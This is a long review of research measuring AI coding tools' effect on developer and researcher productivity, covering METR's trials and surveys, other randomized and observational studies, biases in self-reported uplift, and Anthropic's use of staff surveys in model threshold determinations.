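METR's February post proposes several other ways to study AI's effect on productivity, including shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. A developer who won't give up AI for months might do so for a few days at a high enough rate. This would be the most direct fix because it keeps real tasks and a real no-AI condition. But the pay needed rises as AI improves and is highest for the developers who gain most from it, so a fixed rate would still tend to lose them. A few days may also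 be too short to capture larger projects or the habits people develop around a new tool.

Another option is to randomize by developer, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. People would then have less reason to sort their tasks before random assignment, and they could organize all their work around agents, making parallel work easier to study. However, METR expects even more people to refuse to join, since they might have to work entirely without AI. The trial would also have less statistical power, because METR's 57 developers would provide only 57 random assignments instead of more than 800. Differences in skill between developers would no longer cancel out, as they do when each person works both with and without AI.

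Giving everyone the same task removes the choice of tasks but makes the trial somewhat less realistic. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of such tools, notes that trials become more realistic but smaller when developers bring their own work. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) objects that assigned tasks can't show whether developers get more done in their actual jobs. A developer may be much faster with AI at a task they would never have chosen, or may be held up in their real work by things the task leaves out.

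METR has since tried a version of this design in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026, Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned people to work with one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each person had eight hours of active human time for the same task, making a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times (8 / 4.4).

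This task is closer to AI research than most of the open-source work in METR's earlier trials. Counting active human time also allows an agent to keep running while the person does something else. But the study is a pilot on one task, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its full posts. Running time is also an unusually clear goal that an agent can measure itself after every change, whereas many research decisions offer no such feedback.

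The 1.8 figure compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, so it doesn't give the total effect of AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.1 times as fast on this task as they would be with no AI, Fable 5 would make them about 2 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 already made them 3 times as fast, the figure for Fable 5 would be about 5.4. Repeating the comparison with each new model could track how quickly assistance is improving, but someone would still have to measure at least one model against no AI to work out the total effect. METR does not appear to have published another trial with a no-AI condition between February and early December 2026.

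METR has also pursued approaches that need no random assignment. METR (2026) published a survey of technical workers in May, and Kinniment and colleagues tested the models directly. Amy Deng at METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of the organization's technical staff, from January 2026. Deng estimated the human time spent by adding up the ten-minute periods in which a person typed at least one message, counting each period once however many agents were running. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts of the work without AI.

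Dividing the second number by the first gave each person's time savings, which ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The colleague with the highest figure averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. That fits the idea that one-task-at-a-time trials miss some of the savings from running several agents at once, but a sample of seven people is too small to show that running more agents caused the larger savings.

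Deng calls these figures a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the 34 human estimates Deng collected, and most were too long. The transcripts also leave out meetings and other work done without Claude Code, so the gain over a whole day is smaller. Some of the work would never have happened without AI, including three and a half of eight code changes sampled from one person, which made up about 47% of that person's estimated no-AI time.

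The missing no-AI comparison is therefore still a problem, because a model's guess replaces someone doing the work by hand. Epoch AI, a research group, had the same problem when it analyzed the output of engineers who build Codex. It also relied on noisy model estimates, and it treated the implied time saving as an upper bound because of task substitution.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. The staggered timing lets researchers compare changes at firms that have just adopted a tool with changes at firms that haven't yet, without asking anyone to give up AI. But adoption isn't random, and early adopters might have changed differently even without AI. The method also needs firms that still work without the tool, and a frontier AI company whose staff already use agents every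 day has no close counterpart that works without them.

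## Other productivity experiments and why results conflict

Most experiments by groups other than METR have found that AI coding tools help programmers, but the estimates range from no detectable change to finishing a task in less than half the time. The early trials tested tools that suggest code as a programmer types. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover agents, though most compare people who chose to use an agent with people who didn't.

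### Trials of code-completion tools

The best-known number comes from a single exercise, described by Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript, and gave GitHub Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within 30 minutes to $20 for taking more than 150. Timing stopped when the program passed all 12 automated tests.

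Thirty-five programmers in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 for those without, a 56% reduction (confidence interval 21% to 89%). *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the 56% figure as the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers. The task suited Copilot because it was short and clearly specified, with little existing code to fit into.

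The freelancers' average estimate of Copilot's effect on their productivity was a 35% increase. They underestimated the help they got, while the developers in METR's first trial overestimated it. But the group without Copilot gave the same average estimate after watching a one-minute video, so these estimates may reflect expectations more than experience.

Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company each gave a random subset of its developers a code-completion tool to use in their ordinary work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) pooled the data on 4,867 developers. Those using the tool completed 26% more tasks, as counted by pull requests (proposed code changes that others can review before they are merged into a project). The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

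The companies' separate results are noisy. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, by Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, lists a 2024 write-up by Cui's team among the field experiments that found no significant change in merged pull requests. It also lists *Dear Diary* (2024), another randomized workplace trial, among them.

Google's internal trial gave everyone the same task, but a harder one than the web server. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) had 96 Google engineers do a complex task typical of a large company's software, some with three AI features and some without. AI shortened the time by about 21%. The researchers warn that this result, from Google's own tools in the summer of 2024, may not hold for other tools or later years.

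### Studies of coding agents

The strongest randomized evidence on agents comes from social science. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial that began in March 2026 among researchers who didn't yet use coding agents regularly. A recruitment notice posted by Columbia University describes it as an MIT study with accounts donated by Anthropic. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (2026), 400 researchers received two months of free access, 560 served as controls, and about 80% of each group answered the final survey after six months.

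Researchers with access to Claude Code started 14% more empirical projects. They submitted or posted 3.5% more papers, with a confidence interval of −6.4% to +14.5%, and an AI grader rated their papers no better than the control group's. *클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, names writing and access to data as the bottlenecks. Six months is also a short time in academic publishing. Because the interval for papers includes 14%, the trial can't show that papers increased less than new projects did.

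The two groups' use of AI didn't differ much, which probably shrank the measured effect. By Anthropic's figures, 34% of the researchers with free access used AI for data cleaning, compared with 25% of the controls. The trial therefore measures the effect of offering free access, and the effect of regular use could be considerably larger.

Microsoft's study of its early-2026 rollout is larger but not randomized. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied engineers who used Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the week of January 5. They predicted what these engineers would have produced without the tools, based on the output of engineers who never used either. The adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted over the next four months, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened the previous October, they found no effect,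 which makes a pre-existing trend a less likely explanation. Microsoft's engineers already had older versions of Copilot, so the 24% is the gain from adding agents to other AI tools.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told staff to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times the earlier level. The study compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and attributed a factor of 1.46 to each person's own adoption and use. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and the data can't show how much of it AI caused.

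Even the 1.46 estimate depends on the method. With two stricter comparison groups, the estimated average effect of adoption is about 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows as people use the tools more.

In June 2026, a US export-control directive cut off all access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, creating a different kind of experiment. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Yining Hua tracked 297 developers who had used the model and mostly fell back on Opus 4.8 during the cutoff. Having Fable 5 raised the share of their pull requests that merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with an interval of −1.4 to +4.3. That share was already about 93% before the model's release, so it had little room to rise.

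| Who | Tools | Tasks | Measure | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95 freelancers, randomized (Peng and colleagues) | Copilot completion, 2022 | One small web server | Time to finish | −56% |
| 4,867 developers at three companies, randomized (Cui and colleagues) | Code completion | Their own work | Completed tasks | +26% |
| 96 Google engineers, randomized (Paradis and colleagues) | Three internal AI features, 2024 | One complex company task | Time on task | About −21% |
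| 960 social scientists, randomized (Anthropic) | Claude Code, 2026 | Their own research | Projects started; papers submitted or posted | +14%; +3.5% (not significant) |
| Microsoft engineers who adopted early, not randomized (Murphy-Hill and colleagues) | Claude Code and Copilot CLI, 2026 | Their own work | Merged pull requests | +24% |
| 802 developers at one company, not randomized (He and colleagues) | Cursor and Claude Code, 2025–2026 | Their own work | Pull requests | +46% |
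| 297 Fable 5 users and 8,908 controls, natural experiment (Hua) | Fable 5 against mostly Opus 4.8 | Their own public projects | Share merged within a week | +1.4 points (not significant) |

### What explains the differences

Researchers rarely measure the same thing. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counted 187 different productivity markers in the literature, while a typical study uses five.

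Arithmetic explains some of the apparent conflict between results for time and results for output. Cutting a task from 161 minutes to 71 makes someone about 2.3 times as fast at it. If a developer spends 40 hours of every 100 on such tasks and AI doesn't affect the rest, those 40 hours shrink to about 18. The same work then takes 78 hours instead of 100, so output can rise by 29%. A large effect on one task is therefore compatible with the 26% increase in output that Cui and colleagues found over whole jobs.

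The same arithmetic can't explain a rise in output if AI slows people down. If AI made those 40 hours of tasks take 19% longer, as in METR's first trial, output would fall by about 7%. The number of pull requests could still rise if people ran several agents at once or split their work into smaller changes. Splitting doesn't seem to explain the gain at the company with the doubling target, where the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

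A merged pull request may also mean less than it used to. At that company, the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, although the share of changes the company reversed did not rise. In Hua's sample, developers merged 95% of the pull requests themselves. Time and pull request counts also don't measure what people learn from the work. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomized trial of 52 developers in which comprehension scores were lower after working with AI, except when developers used it for explanations.

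The age of the code matters too. In a study by He and colleagues, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. METR found a slowdown in old projects that the developers knew well, while Peng found a large speed-up in an almost empty one. The newer repositories also used more modern programming languages, so age may not fully explain the difference.

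Seniority is a poor explanation for the conflicting results, because the studies differ on who gains most. Less experienced freelancers appeared to benefit more from Copilot. At Microsoft, junior engineers and senior managers both gained more than the people in between, while He and colleagues found no significant difference among levels of engineer. The pattern is more consistent for time spent coding, since people who coded more hours a day got more from AI in both Peng's trial and Google's.

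How people came to use the tools may matter as much as who they are. Faisal reports that in the social-science study, researchers who had already adopted agents posted 27% more papers than those who hadn't, compared with a 3.5% difference in the randomized part. Long practice might explain some of that gap, but much of it is probably a selection effect. The same problem could inflate the results from Microsoft and from the company with the doubling target, whose early adopters were far more productive than their colleagues before they had AI. Comparing people with their own past output removes such stable differences, but it doesn't help if someone takes up AI just as their workload changes.

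### Conflicts that remain

Old, familiar code can explain why AI helped METR's first group of developers less than others, but not why it slowed them down. The estimate for older repositories at He's company is small but positive, and Google's engineers worked faster on a complex task when they used tools from 2024. Chance and differences in tools may both have contributed to the slowdown.

The studies also disagree on how much better models help. In METR's pilot on a fixed research task, people with Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. Hua found almost no difference between Fable 5 and the later Opus 4.8. Across six other model upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't, with an interval of −4.9% to +10.2%. The number of pull requests merged has no ceiling, so the already high merge rate can't fully explain why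 the measured differences were so small.

Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. If so, a stronger model would help a lot on a hard task assigned by an experimenter but barely raise a count of everyday changes. This is plausible, but nobody has tested both outcomes on the same people. He and colleagues also looked for an extra gain among AI users after three model releases and found none, though their estimates are imprecise because few developers still worked without AI (only 36 after Opus 4.6's release).

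It is also unclear whether gains last. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite an earlier study of the Cursor editor in open-source projects, where the boost disappeared by the third month. At Microsoft, the boost was still 20% in March and April. The researchers suggest that newer tools may explain the difference, or that the earlier study averaged over whole projects as less enthusiastic people joined in. Output at Microsoft rose by 25% in weeks when engineers used Copilot CLI and by 11% when they used Claude Code, even though developers elsewhere tended to rate Claude Code more highly. The researchers think Microsoft, which owns Copilot CLI's maker, GitHub, may have fitted that tool better to its own way of working.

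### Carrying the results over to a frontier laboratory

None of these studies measured AI researchers at a frontier company using its unreleased models. Google builds such models, but the participants in its trial were software engineers, and the tools they used are now more than two years old. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (Wani, 2026) notes that randomized trials are generally hard to run on a technology that changes this fast while adoption grows.

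Several differences suggest larger gains at a laboratory. Its staff have stronger models, can adapt the tools to their own systems, and probably use them more than most programmers do. The company with the doubling target set no limit on AI spending. Its heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while average users gained 5% to 26% and light users gained nothing. But productive people may use AI more, and the heavy users' output had fluctuated widely before they adopted it, so the threefold figure is a poor forecast for a laboratory full of heavy users.

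Other differences point toward a smaller effect on research than on code. The social-science trial is the only one here that followed research projects from start to finished paper, and coding was only part of that work. Additional projects could produce results sooner in AI research, which doesn't face academic journals' delays, but AI researchers have to wait for chips. Faster coding could also overload the people who check the work. At He's company, pull requests per reviewer doubled.

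Given these limits, a laboratory couldn't use the 24% at Microsoft to rule out a doubling of progress, because its own staff may gain much more from better models. It also couldn't show a doubling of progress by reporting twice as many pull requests, since He's company did double its pull requests and its researchers still couldn't say how much of the increase AI had caused.

The methods may carry over to AI laboratories better than the numbers do. A laboratory has detailed records of who used which model and when, and it could give a new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before everyone else. Like METR's pilot, this experiment would compare two models but would not measure the total effect of AI.

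## What technical workers say about their own uplift

When METR surveyed technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent said that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. The median reported speedup was threefold. AI companies ask their own staff similar questions and use the answers in threshold determinations, so it matters what people mean by their estimates and how inaccurate those estimates tend to be.

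### METR's survey of 349 workers

METR collected the answers between February and April. The 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had programmed for 12 years and used coding agents for seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

METR found participants through GitHub, university and conference directories, X, and its own staff and their professional networks. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, while its staff and their contacts responded at a much higher rate. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each.

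METR asked one question about speed and three about value, meaning anything that "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". In outline, the value questions were:

- How many months would you have needed without AI to match the value of last month's work?
- How many copies of you, equally skilled but without AI, would your team have to hire to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

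Someone who thinks AI doubles the value of their work should answer "two months" to the "months" question and "one half" to the "fraction" question. Their answer to the "copies" question should be two or slightly more, since splitting a job between people loses some efficiency. The actual answers didn't fit this pattern, because the "months" and "fraction" questions gave noticeably different results and the answers for "copies" were not clearly higher than those for "months". A company that asked only one of the three questions could have reported a median of 1.4 or 2 for the same people, depending on which question it chose.

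METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3 in March 2025, reported 2 for March 2026 and expected 2.5 in March 2027. The recalled figure is close to the speed-up that developers in METR's first trial expected at the time, but AI slowed those developers down. The survey covered different people, but they may have overestimated AI's effect in 2025 in the same way.

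METR expected the speed answers to be higher than the value answers, and was surprised that the gap was not wider. For example, an academic who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would take 30 times as long by hand has a speed uplift of 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even if AI speeds up nothing else. The gap may be smaller than expected because people were thinking of speed when they answered the value questions, which METR thinks is common. If so, the value medians are too high.

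### Checks on the answers

METR gave respondents penalty points for careless or contradictory answers, such as claiming more experience with AI agents than with language models of any kind. Of the 359 respondents, it removed the 10 with the most points. Only about a third had no flags, although some flags were minor, such as skipping a question. Moving the cutoff doesn't change most of the results, but it can change the median for speed.

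A respondent's answers to the different value questions were moderately correlated, which suggests people were not answering at random. They could still be consistently wrong, as the developers in METR's first trial were.

METR also asked how much pay people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of salary, which seems consistent with a large benefit. METR considers this weak evidence because Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the salaries, some respondents offered more than they earned, and most of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer.

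METR's own employees reported the smallest value gains of any group in the survey. METR suggests four possible reasons:

- They know about the gap between felt and measured uplift, and adjust their answers toward the truth.
- They know about the gap and adjust too far.
- They do different kinds of work.
- They have less freedom to move to tasks where AI would add a lot of value.

METR leans weakly toward the first explanation, which would mean that most other respondents overstated their gains. But if METR's employees adjusted too far, the other respondents could be right. The survey can't distinguish these possibilities because nobody measured the employees' true value uplift. Deng's analysis of Claude Code transcripts covered seven of the employees, but it estimated speed rather than value.

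METR then examined the seven respondents who claimed an uplift of 10 or more on at least two value questions. It was able to check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described agents doing things that METR found hard to believe. One seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge.

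METR could not confirm a tenfold gain in value for anyone. Its review was informal and relied partly on the reviewers' own sense of what agents can do. It also covered only the most extreme answers, which are the most likely to be mistakes and which came from seven of 349 people, too few to change a median much.

### Anthropic's staff in August 2025

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, when Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were the most capable models available. On average, they said that they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it raised their productivity by 50%. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a 20% productivity gain.

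Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire for this study, measured productivity with options such as "I get 40-60% more done in the same time". Six of the eight options were gains. The highest was "more than 100%", so people who had tripled their output and people who had increased it tenfold would give the same answer. Fourteen percent of respondents chose that option, and the average depends on the value assigned to it. Using +300% instead of +100% would raise the average by 28 percentage points. At least half of the respondents to METR's 2026 speed question would have fallen in this top option.

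Some of the extra work people get done may have little value. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise, such as interactive dashboards, tedious documentation and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. Since they used Claude in 59% of their work, this new work made up about 16% of their total. If that 16% was worthless, the 50% gain would shrink to 26% (1.5 × 0.84 = 1.26). The new work was presumably worth something, so these answers imply a value uplift of very roughly 1.3× to 1.5×.

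Individual results varied widely around the averages. Some people spent significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to debug or understand its code. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work.

Anthropic notes that the survey result roughly matches a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer per day after its engineers adopted Claude Code. But both numbers would rise if engineers did more small tasks, so their agreement is poor evidence of added value. *Vibe Coding* rates the study's evidence for objective productivity claims as low.

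Anthropic also suggests that METR's first trial may not apply to its staff, because they said they tended not to give Claude the kinds of tasks on which METR had found AI least helpful, such as those requiring unwritten knowledge of the code. The staff may have learned to delegate well, but METR's developers could also choose when to use AI, and it still slowed them down.

About half of the 132 responses came from posts in Anthropic's Slack channels. The other 64 came from direct messages to 207 people, a response rate of 31%. Anthropic acknowledges that people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to reply. The answers were not anonymous, which could have discouraged employees from criticizing their company's product.

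### Fast work of little value

A hypothetical researcher works 40 hours a week with AI. She spends 30 hours on core work, which AI makes 1.2 times as fast. She spends the other 10 on dashboards that would take 80 hours to build without AI but are worth only as much as 12 hours of unaided core work.

Without AI, the same week's work would take 30 × 1.2 + 80 = 116 hours, so the speed uplift is 116 / 40 = 2.9.

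To find the value uplift, we value all the work in hours of unaided core work. With AI, the core work is worth 36 hours and the dashboards 12, for a total of 48. Without AI, the researcher would skip the dashboards and do 40 hours of core work, so the value uplift is 48 / 40 = 1.2.

| Researcher's week with AI | Speed uplift | Value uplift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 hours of core work | 1.2 | 1.2 |
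| 30 hours of core work, 10 on dashboards worth 12 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 30 hours of core work, 10 on dashboards worth 4 | 2.9 | 1.0 |

The dashboards raise the speed uplift from 1.2 to 2.9 but don't make the week any more valuable. In METR's survey, this researcher could accurately answer 2.9 for speed, and 1.2 months or 83% for value.

METR (2026) calls work that people do only because AI has made it cheap a "Cadillac task". In a note on task substitution, it shows that under some simplifying assumptions:

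uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The old tasks are what someone would do in a typical day without AI, and the new tasks are what they do once they have it. The uplift on each set is the time the tasks take without AI divided by the time they take with it. Measuring only the old tasks misses the benefit of switching to work that AI makes easier, while measuring only the new ones overstates the benefit, because nobody would choose that mix of work without AI.

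METR gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer keeps the same split, producing four documents and eight pull requests. The original day's work would take six hours with AI, an uplift of 8 / 6 ≈ 1.33. The new day's work would take 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 12 / 8 = 1.5. If value is √(documents × pull requests), it rises by a factor of √32 / √16 ≈ 1.41.

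If a pull request instead takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the three figures become 1.67, 2.24 and 3. The more unevenly AI helps with different tasks, the less we can infer about value from a speed figure.

The ordering assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their work to maximize value. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, questions the second assumption, noting that colleagues have used AI to visualize a project's task dependencies and to redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Kwa also suspects that people spend more time coding because AI has made it more fun. In the last row of the table, where the dashboards are worth only four hours, the researcher gets no value uplift and would do better to use AI only for core work.

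### Sources of misjudgment

The hypothetical researcher's answer of 2.9 is accurate, but only as a measure of speed. People can also misjudge the quantity they have in mind.

To give any multiplier, technical workers have to imagine doing the work without AI, which probably gets harder the longer they have relied on it. Reported savings can also fall while the tools improve. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes an annual survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. METR's respondents, who compared 2025 and 2026 in one sitting, described a rise. Atlassian's developers may have become more realistic, or different people may have answered.

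Waiting time is easy to forget. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in METR's first trial describes looking at social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it finished. The developer was more conscientious during the trial and did this much less, so ordinary work may involve more lost time than METR recorded.

AI tools may also create work for people other than the programmer using them. Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and more code changes needed revision. A programmer could correctly report saving an hour without knowing that a reviewer had spent an extra hour on the code. According to InfoQ, engineering leaders in Atlassian's survey said they spent more time than developers did managing and correcting AI output.

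If a question is vague, people may answer according to how much they like the tool. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports on 2,898 engineers surveyed about GitHub Copilot. Eighty-six percent were satisfied, yet around 60% said it saved them less than an hour. Nearly 400 were very satisfied while saving only half an hour a week. People may also answer according to how often they use a tool. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) cites a large study in which Copilot users who accepted more of its suggestions felt more productive.

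Wittig and Mailach point out that positively worded survey statements can make harm look like a lack of benefit. Someone whom AI slows down can only disagree with "AI makes me more productive", which is the same answer that someone it doesn't affect can give.

Finally, people who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. METR suspects that people who finish a long survey about AI have thought about it more than most or hold unusual views. Its second trial had the opposite problem because it lost keen users who refused to work without AI. Surveys and trials could therefore disagree even if everyone judged their own uplift perfectly.

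### Subtracting 40 points

The developers in METR's first trial overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, but it isn't obvious what to subtract those 40 points from when correcting other self-reports.

Becker and colleagues measured the percentage change in the time a task takes. A worker who reports being three times as fast is claiming a 67% reduction in time. Subtracting 40 points leaves a 27% reduction, or about 1.4 times as fast. Subtracting 0.4 from the multiplier instead would give 2.6. The trial's developers overestimated their relative speed by a factor of about 1.5, and dividing the worker's reported multiplier by that gives 2.

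| Reported speed uplift | Subtract 40 points of time saved | Subtract 0.4 from the multiplier | Divide by 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 9.6 | 6.7 |

Subtracting from the time saved also caps the speed uplift a company can find, however good AI becomes. If AI did all of someone's work instantly, the correction would reduce the reported saving from 100% to 60%, which is a speed uplift of 2.5.

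The correction also fails on the Copilot trial by Peng and colleagues. The freelancers estimated a 35% productivity gain, equivalent to about 26% less time. Subtracting 40 points would mean that Copilot made them 14% slower, but they finished in 56% less time. Their own estimate was 30 points too low, and the correction would make it 70 points too low. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the two trials and concludes that AI can exceed expectations on well-defined tasks.

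The trial's tools are also out of date. METR's November pilot found a large speed-up from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, and even Opus 4.6 is much newer than the models in the trial. Nobody knows whether people's errors in judging their own speed-up have grown or shrunk since then. The participant who described drifting off to social media also thought it would be a mistake to still be citing the result three months later. That may be too strict for the finding that experienced people can misjudge AI's effect, but it is reasonable for the exact size of the gap between estimated and measured speed-up.

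Comparing many studies doesn't give a better correction for self-reports. *Vibe Coding* finds a gap of about 70 percentage points between the highest productivity claims, which come from self-reports and vendors, and the lowest, which come from independent measurement. METR agrees that surveys tend to give higher numbers than experiments. But it notes that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so better AI could explain part of the difference.

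### The case for surveys

Surveys can cover many people at low cost. METR paid its 349 respondents roughly $49,000 in total. By a similar calculation, it paid the 16 developers in its first trial about $74,000 for their work on the tasks. Neither figure includes METR's staff time.

Surveys are also practical inside an AI company. Employees can report on an unreleased model without giving up AI for half their tasks, and outsiders don't need access to the company's code. Employees can also describe their whole job, including planning and choosing experiments, while most productivity trials cover only programming.

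METR recommends that companies wanting to track AI research acceleration use a large enough sample and carefully define the question about value. It also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge employees' gains more objectively than the employees do.

Managers would need to be close to the work, however. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives at ordinary firms in four countries. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average. They may have been right, or they may have been too far from the work to notice a change.

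Redwood Research would rather survey employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and are interested in AI forecasting, even if they aren't representative. METR's employees probably come close to that description, and they gave the lowest answers in METR's survey. The choice of respondents may therefore affect the result as much as the wording of the question does.

METR would shorten its survey because many participants complained of fatigue. It also wants to survey the same people again to see whether those who predicted an uplift of 2.5 for March 2027 report one then. It suggests making the question about giving up pay more realistic by taking away some respondents' AI tools for a month. This would give people a reason to answer carefully, but METR would again have to find people willing to work without AI.

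## Staff surveys in Anthropic's model assessments

When Anthropic releases or announces a new Claude model, it publishes a system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks. In the cards for four models, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic reported what its technical staff thought the model could do for their research. The first survey was a small addition to benchmark results. By February 2026, the survey was the main support for concluding that a model had not reached a threshold. In April, staff reported a roughly fourfold productivity uplift from Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had to explain why that did not mean progress had doubled.

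The August 2025 survey of 132 employees was a separate study, about Claude in general rather than one new model.

| Model | Respondents | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? | Reported productivity gain | Weight in the determination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4, May 2025 | 4; selection not stated | 0 of 4 said yes | No figure | Supplement to benchmarks |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18, mostly from the 30 heaviest Claude Code users | 0 of 18 said yes | Median 100%, mean 220% | Supplement to nearly saturated benchmarks |
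| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16, including general research and infrastructure staff | 0 of 16 said it could within three months, after follow-ups | 30% to 700%; median 100%, mean 152% | Main support |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026, first survey | 18; selection not stated | 1 said yes; 4 saw a 50% chance within three months | No figure | Minor support |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026, second survey | Technical staff; number not stated | No result reported | Geometric mean of about 4× | One step in an argument about progress |

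A gain of 100% means twice as productive, or 2×.

### Supplementing the benchmarks

For Opus 4, a few members of the technical staff spent over two hours trying the model on their own AI research tasks. They kept notes and transcripts, then estimated how much more productive it made them. Anthropic also asked them directly whether the model could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model explains that the company surveyed staff because a representative set of research tasks might cost more to build, and work less well, than measuring AI's effect on real work inside the company.

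For the entry-level threshold then in force, Anthropic decided that the survey would support a rule-out if fewer than half the participants thought the model could automate a junior researcher and the median estimate of the productivity boost was below 3×. None of the four participants thought Opus 4 could do this. Anthropic reported "some productivity gains" but published no estimates, so readers can't check the second condition. This mattered little because Opus 4 scored 0.355 on a set of research tasks where any score below 0.6 was enough for a rule-out.

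Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on those tasks six months later. Anthropic could no longer rely on benchmarks alone, and said its decision to rule out the threshold was "also informed by" a survey of 18 employees. Most of them were among the company's 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. The employees went through the same exercise, and Anthropic kept the same two conditions. Two participants called the model a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with caveats, but none thought it had crossed the threshold.

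The productivity condition held because Anthropic had chosen the median. The median gain was 100%, or 2×, but the mean was 220%, or 3.2×, which would have exceeded a limit of 3×. Only nine of the 18 reported a gain of 100% or more, so those nine must have averaged at least 340%, or about 4.4×, for the mean to reach 220%. The two halves of the group therefore reported very different gains, and neither average represents both.

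Most participants said they would rather lose Opus 4.5 than lose Claude Code. Anthropic concluded that the software around the model contributed more to the uplift than the model did. But participants who lost Opus 4.5 could presumably have used an older model in Claude Code, whereas losing Claude Code would have meant giving up their usual agent. The answers do suggest that much of the reported uplift was not specific to Opus 4.5, which complicates using them for a determination about that model alone.

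### The main support for a rule-out

By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research. Anthropic wrote that its determination "rests primarily on an internal survey of Anthropic staff", though elsewhere in the model's system card it gives equal weight to qualitative impressions of the model.

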